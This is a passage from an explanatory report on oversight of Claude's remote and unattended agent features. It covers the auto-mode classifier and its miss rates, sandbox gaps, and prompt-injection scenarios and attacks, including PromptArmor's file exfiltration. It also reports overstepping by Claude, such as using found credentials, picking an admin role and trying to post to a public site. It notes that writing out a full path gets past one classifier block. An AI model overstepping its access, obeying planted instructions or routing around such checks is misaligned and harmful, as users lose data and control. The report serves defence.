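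Cowork has its own three approval modes: "Manually approve"; "Automatically approve", which screens each action for safety; and "Skip all approvals", in which nothing checks Claude's actions. Even in that mode, Claude must ask before it permanently deletes a file, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*.

### What still needs a person

No Claude Code mode automatically approves the following:

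- actions that match one of the user's ask rules
- connector tools for which the organization requires approval
- Claude's multiple-choice questions, and MCP tools that require an answer from the user
- `rm` and `rmdir` commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the home folder or the project folder itself
- reads outside the project folders, if the user has blocked them
- some messages between separate Claude sessions.

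In auto and bypass modes, the user has two minutes to answer the deletion prompt in the terminal before Claude Code denies the command and Claude continues working. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies such deletions immediately, without prompting. The check recognizes only some commands, so another program could still delete the same folder. Users in bypass mode can turn the prompt off with the `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` setting.

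In non-interactive mode (the `-p` option), Claude can't ask multiple-choice questions or request approval for a plan. In current versions, these runs start in Manual mode unless the user chooses another, and Claude Code denies any action that would need a prompt unless a rule or another program approves it. A nightly script that sets no mode or rules will therefore finish without waiting for approval, but it may not have changed anything.

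### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes two problems that Anthropic saw in its own use of Claude and tuned the classifier to catch. Sometimes Claude was overeager, for example using a credential it found. At other times it made an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. Anthropic also wants the classifier to stop prompt injection and any model that pursues its own goals, though it said it didn't see the latter in practice.

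Each action goes through up to three steps.

1. Claude Code applies the user's rules. It sets aside broad allow rules, such as one for any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. It allows reading and most edits in the project folder, where the user can review and undo changes through version control. Protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, get a further check.
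3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and connector calls.

Even in auto mode, Claude Code asks for permission the first time Claude tries to read a file outside the project folders. A developer who leaves Claude running overnight and has never answered this prompt could find it on the screen in the morning.

#### What the classifier reads

The classifier is a second AI model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. It reads the user's messages, the CLAUDE.md instructions and the actions Claude has taken, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic does not give the classifier Claude's explanations or the results of Claude's actions.

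The classifier doesn't receive Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to talk it into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already approved something. It also doesn't receive the results of Claude's actions, because a web page or file could contain text meant to manipulate it. If a file tells Claude to send the project's passwords to a website, the classifier receives only Claude's attempt to send them, not the file's instruction. A separate check scans the results for hostile text before Claude reads them.

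Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the explanations and results, but this made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. When given only the actions, it caught the most harmful ones but also blocked things users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If Claude deletes "job abc123", it may have found that name in a list or made it up. The classifier blocks some deletions that use a variable for the folder's name, because it can't determine which folder Claude would delete. Claude can get past this block by writing out the full path.

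#### Two stages and a test of consent

The first stage answers only "block" or "allow", with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass. If the first stage blocks an action, the second reviews the same material and reasons through it before deciding. The slower, more expensive check therefore runs only on the few actions that seem to need it.

The classifier checks whether the user authorized an action, as well as how dangerous it is. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize Claude to delete a batch of them from the team's server. To clear a block, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch Claude may overwrite. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the strictest rules, called hard denies, still apply when the user does this. The built-in hard deny blocks sending private data to outsiders.

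The classifier also applies limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push until I've reviewed it". But it finds them by rereading the conversation, so a limit set in the evening could be lost overnight if Claude Code summarizes the session. A deny rule doesn't have this problem because Claude Code stores it outside the conversation.

If Claude hands part of the job to a subagent, the subagent receives Claude's instructions as though a user had written them. The classifier therefore checks those instructions before the subagent starts, and it also checks the subagent's actions and final report. A Dispatch child task also gets its instructions from another agent, so it would need similar protection.

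#### After a block

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude learns which rule it broke and looks for a safer way to continue the task. Claude Code also adds the action to a list where the user can approve it for another try. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and ordinary permission prompts return until the user approves an action. An unattended session can still stall this way, though much less often than in Manual mode.

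In March, Anthropic said a non-interactive run would end at this point, but the run now continues without the blocked action. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's March post reports two kinds of error on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
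| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of Claude overstepping | 52 | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate matters most because it comes from actions Claude really tried to take, but it represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected these cases from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

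In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated the user as having agreed to it. A user might have asked Claude to "clean up the PR" without saying that Claude could overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and added many rules. In the summer, it worked with Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, which wrote artificial attacks designed to get past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of its attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic published them itself.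 Neither test repeats the one with 52 real cases, so they don't show whether the 17% has fallen, or by how much.

#### An illustrative example

Suppose Claude sends 10,000 actions to the classifier and ten of them are harmful. The number ten is invented, and the example assumes that the March error rates apply. With both stages,

harmless actions blocked = 9,990 × 0.4% ≈ 40

harmful actions allowed = 10 × 17% = 1.7.

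| Check | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| First stage alone | 0.7 | 849 |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 40 |

The second stage avoids about 800 needless blocks and lets through one more harmful action on average. That may be a good trade for code that the developer can restore, but probably not for a live customer database. If all ten harmful actions were attempts to send data to outsiders, the 5.7% rate would apply and about 0.6 would get through on average.

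The classifier would block about 48 actions, and five out of six of them would be harmless. It rarely blocks a harmless action, but harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones. A developer who reviews the blocked list in the morning would mostly find false alarms, and could easily start approving everything on it.

At this rate, a single session would reach its twentieth block after about 4,000 classified actions and then wait for the user.

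### What a sandbox does instead

The classifier reads a command and judges whether it should run. A sandbox instead limits which files and network addresses the command can reach once it's running.

Suppose Claude installs the new payment library overnight. By default, the classifier allows Claude to install packages the project already lists. But a package can run its own setup script, and the classifier may receive only the install command. If the script is malicious, a sandbox can stop it from changing files elsewhere on the computer or contacting an unknown server. Arrange Act Assert, a software developer's blog, points out that human reviewers have the same limitation because they approve the command in front of them, not the chain of programs it starts.

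Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands on macOS, Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux. It's off by default. Once the user turns it on, the operating system limits which websites commands can contact and where they can write, normally the project folder and a temporary folder. These limits also apply to every program a command starts.

The built-in sandbox has several gaps:

- Claude's file tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it.
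- If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may try it again outside. In auto mode the classifier decides whether to allow this, so the limit can still depend on a model's judgement. Strict sandbox mode turns off these retries.
- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. A setting called `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead.
- A command can still delete the project folder, or send data out through a permitted site such as GitHub.

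Anthropic says the built-in sandbox isn't enough for fully unattended work. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container (an isolated environment that shares the computer's operating system), a virtual machine or a similar boundary. It considers this essential in bypass mode and an extra layer of protection in auto mode.

### Cowork compared with local Claude Code

The table compares the degree of isolation in each product. The middle column covers the local version of Cowork and is based on Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*.

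| | Cowork in the cloud | Cowork on the user's computer | Claude Code on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | A temporary environment on Anthropic's servers | A virtual machine | Directly on the computer, unless the user adds a sandbox |
| If isolation fails to start | Anthropic doesn't say | Commands stop, but file and web tools keep working | With the built-in sandbox, commands normally run without it |
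| What isolation doesn't limit | Connectors, the browser, connected folders and computer use | File access, web requests and local MCP servers | With the built-in sandbox, file tools, MCP servers and hooks |

Where Claude runs matters most when it runs a bad command. A faulty cleanup script in cloud Cowork may destroy its temporary environment, but it can't freely search the user's hard drive. In local Claude Code without a sandbox, the same script could delete anything the user can, if the permission checks let it run.

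Cowork's isolation protects much less against mistaken actions Claude takes through connected services, such as sending an email it shouldn't have. Pluto Security found a similar gap in the older local version. The virtual machine was a strong boundary, but the Chrome integration worked outside it and could access websites where the user was already signed in. Computer use has no sandbox, because Claude operates the user's real screen.

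### A classifier or fixed limits

Anthropic argues for auto mode on the grounds that people approve nearly all permission prompts, and many turn them off. If the alternative is bypass mode, a classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions is a great improvement. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be less safe for someone who reads every command carefully, and still recommends human review for important changes to live systems.

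Its strongest evidence that auto mode beats ordinary human review is a study of 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would hardly have helped. Both missed 110.

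That probably overstates the advantage in real work, because the testers were using a practice environment and had no code of their own to lose. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete a month of work. But even reviewers who did several times better than the testers could still miss more than auto mode did.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. The percentages also exclude sessions that weren't flagged, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

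The opposing view is that an agent needs firm limits more than better approvals. Docker, which has a commercial interest because it makes sandboxes for coding agents, argues for "clear isolation boundaries, not a stream of permission prompts". Its complaint is about prompts, but the argument also applies to a classifier, which can misread a command or wrongly infer that the user consented. Even if that happens, the agent can't leak customer data from a container that holds none.

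Anthropic replies that sandboxes take work to maintain. Users have to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host computer weakens the isolation. Sandbox limits are also too coarse to prevent some mistakes. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the administrative role, but a sandbox that let Claude reach the cloud provider would have allowed either role, because both requests go to the same place. In another incident, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked that too, but a sandbox that didn't permit the site would have stopped it without any need to interpret the request.

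The choice therefore depends on what the task needs access to. The overnight library change needs a copy of the code, the package registry and the payment provider's test server, so the developer can run it in a container with no passwords for the live system. Auto mode can then catch mistakes inside the container, and any it misses can't affect real payments. An agent that manages those live systems, or answers customers' emails, needs access that could cause harm. A sandbox can't replace judgement in those cases, so the developer would do better to have the agent ask before the few actions that would be hard to undo, even if the job sometimes has to wait until morning.

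## Hostile content and an agent nobody is watching

An agent that answers customers' emails has to read whatever strangers send. Some of those emails may contain a prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Neither a channel's sender allowlist nor the Claude app's sign-in prevents this, because both check who assigned the work, and that person is genuine.

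Suppose the product manager on the train uses Dispatch to ask Claude to read this week's supplier emails, compare the new prices with a spreadsheet on the office computer, and write back to any supplier that left out a price. One email is from an attacker posing as a supplier. It contains an incomplete price list, followed by an instruction for AI assistants to attach their full price comparison to the reply. If Claude follows the instruction, the attacker gets every supplier's prices.

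The instruction could also be in a web page, a shared document or a Slack message. Users can even deliver it by accident. For example, a developer might forward a customer's complaint to Claude over Telegram and ask what is going wrong. The allowlist lets the whole message through, including any instructions the customer put in it.

According to Anthropic, an attack can succeed only if Claude can read something from outside the sources the user trusts and can take an action that could harm the user. In the example, Claude can do both because it can read the inbox and reply to emails. If Claude could read the emails but not send any, the attacker's email might still distort the comparison, for instance by telling Claude to rank one supplier first, but Claude couldn't email the prices to anyone.

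### From the phone to the inbox

Dispatch puts several steps between the manager's message and the reply to the supplier. Anthropic warns users that a manipulated instruction or a phishing link "could cascade into actions that are difficult or impossible to undo". The table shows how the protections Anthropic describes for Cowork apply to the supplier task.

| Step | Check | What can get past it |
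|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | The Claude sign-in or, on a channel, the sender allowlist | Hostile text that the genuine user forwards |
| Claude reads the emails | Classifiers scan outside content, and Anthropic trains Claude to refuse planted instructions | An instruction that resembles ordinary business |
| Claude runs code | A sandbox, with limits on the sites it can contact | Web searches, page fetches, connectors and the browser |
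| Claude sends a reply | A permission prompt or, in automatic mode, a safety review | In automatic mode, most connector tools set to "Always allow" |
| Claude deletes a file | A prompt before any permanent deletion | Deletions through computer use |

The second row is probably the hardest to improve. "Please send the updated comparison to our new sales address" could be an attack or a normal request from a supplier whose address has changed. A scanner can look for suspicious wording, but only the manager can say whether suppliers should receive that file.

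The "Always allow" setting is easier to overlook. A manager who is tired of approving every email might choose it for the email connector. In automatic mode, the setting also removes the safety review, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. A connector's maker could reasonably leave the sending tool unmarked, since sending an email doesn't destroy anything.

If the manager does get an approval prompt, it concerns the reply, not the email that led to it. The manager asked for replies and expects to approve some, so an attachment that shouldn't be there may be the only clue that something is wrong.

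Dispatch also passes text between agents. The child task that reads the inbox reports to the Dispatch agent, whose thread never resets. If the report repeats the planted instruction, the Dispatch agent could include it in the brief for another child task. That second task would receive the attacker's words as part of its assignment, without ever having opened the email. Anthropic says it scans all untrusted content that reaches Claude, but it doesn't say whether a report from a child task counts as untrusted.

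### What distance adds

Anthropic advises Cowork users to watch for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files or websites they didn't mention, and to stop the task if something looks wrong. A person on a train can't do this, and Dispatch sends back the finished comparison without listing the steps. The manager could read it, find it accurate and have no reason to suspect that Claude had also sent it to a stranger.

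Even a colleague at the office computer might not notice what the agent is doing. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, computer use on recent versions of macOS works in background windows by default, so that people can keep using the machine.

The manager may also find out too late. If Claude sends a competitor the price list at 9:05 and the manager doesn't look at the phone until 9:40, the competitor may already have read it, and stopping the task won't undo that. A deleted file, by contrast, can be restored from a backup.

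People about to leave their desks also have a reason to give the agent more access than it needs, because a missing permission could hold up the whole task. Dispatch starts with every connector the user has already set up in Cowork. The same agent may therefore have access to private files, read messages from strangers and send its own. An agent with only one of these abilities would be much less useful to a thief. Borah (2026) argues in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* that security teams misjudge Cowork when they evaluate it as a chatbot, because it can browse with an employee's logged-in accounts and reach the same company systems as the employee.

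Scheduled tasks can run with even less supervision, because nobody has to be involved on the day they run. They can also be exposed to the same attack repeatedly. A task that summarizes the past week's email every morning may read one hostile message seven times.

### Documented attacks and flaws

On 14 January 2026, two days after Cowork's launch, the security company PromptArmor showed that planted text could make Cowork leak files. Its report, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property documents and then gives Claude a document found online that contains a hidden instruction. When the user asks for an analysis, Claude uploads a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The estimate includes financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

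Cowork's virtual machine blocked most of the internet, but the file still got out because the upload went to one of the few services the machine allowed. The sandbox worked as designed, but the attacker could use those services as well as the user could.

PromptArmor sells monitoring for this kind of risk, and it staged the attack with its own files. It doesn't report any real victims or say how many attempts the attack took. The main demonstration used Haiku, Anthropic's budget model. In a second test, PromptArmor extracted customer records through Opus 4.5, a stronger model known for resisting such attacks better.

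The weakness was older than Cowork. PromptArmor says the security researcher Johann Rehberger found it in Claude's ordinary chat product, and that Anthropic acknowledged it but didn't fix it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025 and places it in Claude Code. Either way, Anthropic had about three months' notice before it launched Cowork. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that by 16 January Anthropic was updating the virtual machine to restrict file access. Anthropic's current safety guide doesn't mention the episode or confirm that the update fixed the weakness.

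Other companies' agents have had similar problems. In May, Willison (2026) drew attention to a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a separate product from Claude Cowork. Its agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and a manipulated message could leak data when the user opened it. Exempting these messages from approval is riskier than it seems, because a remote user is waiting for them and will open them at once.

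In July, Anthropic fixed a confirmed flaw in the permission relay for channels that let deceptive characters appear in previews. If planted text had led Claude to write a command containing those characters, the person approving it might also have been misled. The flaw therefore weakened human approval, one of the main defences against injection.

Neither the January attack nor the relay problem was a flaw in Dispatch or Remote Control. Anthropic's Dispatch guide warns about hostile content but reports no actual attack. This is weak evidence that Dispatch is free of such flaws, because a user guide is an unlikely place to report an attack. Both features also rely on ordinary Cowork or Claude Code sessions, so a weakness in either product could affect a remote task.

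### How often injections succeed

Anthropic publishes injection tests in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. A tester plants instructions in material the model has to read and counts how often the model follows them. When a test allows several attempts, the tester succeeds if any one of them works.

The table shows results for three models released in 2026. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures. The Mythos Preview figures come from *Section 8*, a set of unofficial notes on the model's system card, and the Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

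| Model | Test setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding, without extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, without extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, without extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Computer use | 1 | 0.43% |
| Mythos Preview | General test of planted instructions | 100 | 4.8% |
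| Opus 5 (July) | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The rows come from different tests, so only some are comparable. The two single-attempt results for computer use suggest that the rate fell by about 98% in two months. In Gray Swan's test, the rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for the previous Opus model, 4.8, and 2.0% for Opus 5.

Defenses have improved even faster in browsers. Attacks got through in about 80% of test environments with Opus 4.6 and in one of 148 with Mythos Preview. None succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios used to test Opus 5. That is a very good result, but even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, it would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

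Anthropic has released newer models since then. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, that model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reports. The company ran its agent tests without the safeguards it adds in its products, so the products should do somewhat better. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported an improvement for Haiku 5.5, a successor to the model in PromptArmor's main demonstration, in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. Anthropic covers injection separately in the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November, so Opus 5's rates shouldn't be used as estimates for those models.

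Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as stronger than its predecessor against hostile web pages and tools but weaker against text that users paste in. This matters for remote work because a customer's complaint that a developer forwards over Telegram resembles pasted text. Claude Code labels the message with the channel's name, but the label only identifies the developer's chat and doesn't separate the developer's question from the customer's words. Putting the question first and stating that everything below it is a quotation might help, although an attacker can write text that appears to end the quotation.

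#### Why small rates add up

If an attack succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a rate of 0.1%, roughly the single-attempt result for Mythos Preview in the general test, this gives

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

for 100 attempts. The measured figure was 4.8%, about half as much. The difference is larger for Opus 4.6. A rate of 17.8% per attempt should reach 98% after only 20 attempts, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%. Repeated attempts are evidently not independent. Some tasks and attacks seem to fail however often the tester tries, while others succeed quickly. The formula therefore tends to overstate the risk from repetition, though the risk still grows with the number of attempts.

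A small attack success rate may be tolerable for one user. If the manager's agent reads five hostile emails a month and each has a 0.1% chance of working, the formula gives about a 6% chance of at least one success in a year. The figure of five a month is invented. Most real attackers are probably less skilled than Anthropic's testers.

An attacker doesn't need any particular victim, and one who sends the same email to 100,000 people with such agents could expect about 100 successes at almost no cost. An agent that answers its email may also help the attacker improve, because each reply gives a hint about what worked.

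In late 2025, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* called injection "far from a solved problem". The Decoder's July headline is much more optimistic, and the browser results partly justify it. But an agent started through Dispatch may also read email, local documents and whatever is on the screen, and a browser test covers only part of that.

### Safeguards for computer use

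Computer use has no sandbox, so it needs separate protection, especially when Claude works in accounts that are already signed in.

Anthropic scans the model's activations for signs of injection while Claude operates the screen. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes its input. Because the scan doesn't examine the words of an email directly, as a text filter does, it could in principle catch an attack with unfamiliar wording if the model's internal response resembles its response to known attacks. Anthropic announced the scan along with computer use in March but didn't say how many attacks it catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

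Claude also has to ask before it uses each application. If the manager has approved only the spreadsheet program, a planted instruction to open the company chat would trigger a permission request, and the manager might wonder why Claude needs the chat. But each approval covers the whole application. Once the manager approves the email program, Claude can read, write and send email without asking for access to the program again, even when it is following a planted instruction.

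Anthropic blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps by default. Users can add other apps to a blocklist, and Claude Code or Cowork will then deny any request to use them. Anthropic also recommends keeping Claude out of banking, healthcare and government apps, but it doesn't list these among its default blocks, so users need to add them themselves. Blocking a bank's app presumably doesn't stop Claude from opening the bank's website in a browser it is allowed to use.

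If Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, the computer may open it in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the page from opening. This is often harmless, but some links trigger an action as soon as they open, such as confirming a change to an account.

Claude navigates by taking screenshots, so it can read any private information on the screen. It could presumably also read a stranger's chat message that appears during the task. Anthropic advises users to close sensitive files and apps before starting. With Dispatch, users have to do this before they leave the computer, and it's wise to turn off message previews as well.

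Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds, deleting files or entering sensitive data, but warns users not to rely on this training instead of blocking apps. Computer use isn't available on Team and Enterprise plans.

### The cost of safer use

Before users turn on Dispatch, Anthropic wants them to trust every app and service in the chain, understand which files and accounts Claude can reach, and know how to cut off access quickly. Users should base the decision on what the agents could do, not only on what they plan to ask for. Learning how to cut off access is easy to neglect. Closing the desktop app stops a local task, but someone on a train needs a colleague to close it, or must already know how to use their phone to stop the task or disconnect the email account.

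Most of Anthropic's other advice removes one of the two conditions for an attack. Users can limit what Claude reads by giving it a dedicated folder, keeping financial documents and passwords out of it, and allowing only trusted websites. To limit what Claude does, they can choose manual approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending messages or buying things.

These limits exclude much of the work that makes a remote agent attractive. Gioino used Dispatch to pick out important emails and compile receipts, which meant letting it read financial records and messages from strangers. The test laptop that the company's IT department required was safer, but Dispatch would be of little use on a laptop without the user's normal files and accounts. PromptArmor complained in January that Anthropic told people to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to use it to organize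 their desktops.

Manual approval takes time, and in Dispatch a missed prompt can stop the action altogether. If the manager doesn't respond within ten minutes, the reply to the supplier doesn't go out. That is usually better than sending the wrong file, but a manager who has to approve every reply may gain little by delegating them.

For scheduled tasks, Anthropic recommends starting with summaries and avoiding sensitive files, outgoing messages and purchases. It also tells users to check the results after each run and to pause tasks they no longer need. A daily briefing can follow most of this advice, but a task that pays invoices overnight can't. Under Anthropic's guidance, users remain responsible for everything Claude does for them, including in scheduled tasks they didn't watch.

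A few changes would make the supplier task safer and keep most of its value. The manager could copy only the spreadsheet columns Claude needs into a separate folder, have Claude write the replies as drafts, and require approval for the email connector's sending tool. Claude would still do the slow work of reading and comparing. The manager would send the replies from the train after checking each recipient and opening every attachment, because a polite draft could still have the whole price comparison attached.

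## What changes when nobody watches the agent work

A developer at the terminal can watch each command as Claude moves the payment program to a new library. If Claude starts rewriting the unrelated refund code, the developer can stop it within seconds. A developer who starts the same job from a phone writes the request, perhaps answers two or three questions, and later reviews the finished result. Anthropic tells Dispatch users that "you don't watch each step". They can open the transcript afterwards, but they would find the refund change only after Claude had made it.

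### Four tasks of supervision

Supervising an agent includes setting limits before the work starts, noticing trouble, stopping the agent, and checking the outcome. Distance affects each task differently.

| Task | At the desk | From a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | The user can start with a loose request and correct Claude along the way | The request and the permissions have to be right at the start |
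| Noticing trouble | The user can see a strange command or a stalled task as it happens | The user mostly hears of trouble when Claude asks something |
| Stopping | The user can interrupt at once | It depends on the feature, the connection and whether the user is looking at the phone |
| Checking the outcome | The user has seen some of the work and has the files open | The user gets a result and a summary, often on a small screen |

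Remote users can set limits as well as anyone else if they do it before they leave. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes two kinds of preparation, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Developers wrote standing rules, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with the agent before it started. Even so, they often couldn't tell in advance how much detail the agent needed. A user at the desk can clear up a vague request with a correction or two, but if the user is on a train, Claude may spend an hour on the wrong interpretation.

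People also seem to set limits partly out of habit. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September about how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the answers, compared with only 2% for differences between kinds of work. The other 70% could include a lot of case-by-case judgement. But on average, developers gave agents only slightly less autonomy in security work than in writing documentation, even though a mistake in security work can do far more damage.

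Distance affects a user's ability to notice trouble most, and a user who hasn't noticed trouble won't know to stop Claude. A Remote Control user can stop Claude from the phone while the connection holds, but a "stop" sent over Telegram may wait in the queue until Claude finishes. Remote users therefore rely much more on checking the outcome, when they have to catch whatever they would have noticed at the desk.

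### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) is the largest study of how people supervise Claude. Anthropic analyzed interactive Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions. Anthropic could follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it saw the API calls only one at a time.

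The study measures how long Claude works in one turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. Turn length didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of the rise.

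Experienced users gave Claude more freedom and also interrupted it more often.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for missing access, and 11% to seek approval.

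These stops are especially valuable to a remote user, because a question can reach a phone. But Claude asks only if it recognizes that something is unclear. If a manager writes "clear out the old invoices" to mean "archive them", and Claude is sure the manager means "delete them", it has no reason to ask. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

The API data cover a wider range of agents. About 73% of the tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. These figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Calls that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of the total.

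#### The June update

A second Anthropic analysis, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each user message set off about ten actions, and occasionally more than 100.

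Claude took about 12 actions per message for users it rated as experts in the subject and five for novices. Sessions with users rated intermediate or above reached "verified success" 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. Verified success required both Claude's judgement that the session had succeeded and firm evidence, such as passing tests.

An expert can apparently start a lot of useful work with one good message. But some of that advantage may come from watching Claude and correcting it, which experts give up when they leave the desk, because Claude rated expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected its mistakes. The analysis also excludes non-interactive use, which is the closest thing in Claude Code to unattended work and, according to Anthropic, makes up a substantial share of activity.

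### Do experienced users step in when it matters?

Anthropic interprets the February figures as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action before Claude takes it, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, reporting the same figures, wrote in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since experienced users interrupted nearly twice as often as new users but still didn't interrupt about 91% of turns.

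The averages also don't show that people were watching the sessions they had set to approve everything. Imagine experienced users who approve everything automatically in 40% of their sessions and never interrupt those. If they interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%, and all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rate is

0.40 × 0% + 0.60 × 15% = 9%.

That matches Anthropic's figure, but in this example nobody interrupts an automatic session. Ruling out that possibility would require the interruption rate for automatic sessions alone, which the February post doesn't include.

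Users often interrupted Claude for reasons other than catching a dangerous mistake. In about 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they corrected Claude or gave it missing context in roughly 3% of turns.

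The experienced users may also have worked differently from the start. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action.

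Independent studies give mixed support. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who regularly used agents, and most of them rarely watched. They gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, at most glanced at the log, and reviewed the result. An unusually long run was one of the few signs that made them suspicious. When they caught a mistake midway, some found it easier to restart the agent with a better request than to steer it back.

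Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who grant agents more autonomy compensate with other precautions. None of the 110 comparisons linked autonomy to greater use of safeguards, such as restricted access or extra human review. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without a close look. The data are self-reported, and someone could still watch an agent carefully without using the listed safeguards. But if experienced users were replacing approvals with closer supervision, some sign of it should probably have appeared.

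#### Why the figures may not apply to a phone

Anthropic published the February study six days before it released Remote Control and about a month before it released Dispatch and channels, so the study's interruption rates can't reflect the use of any of these features.

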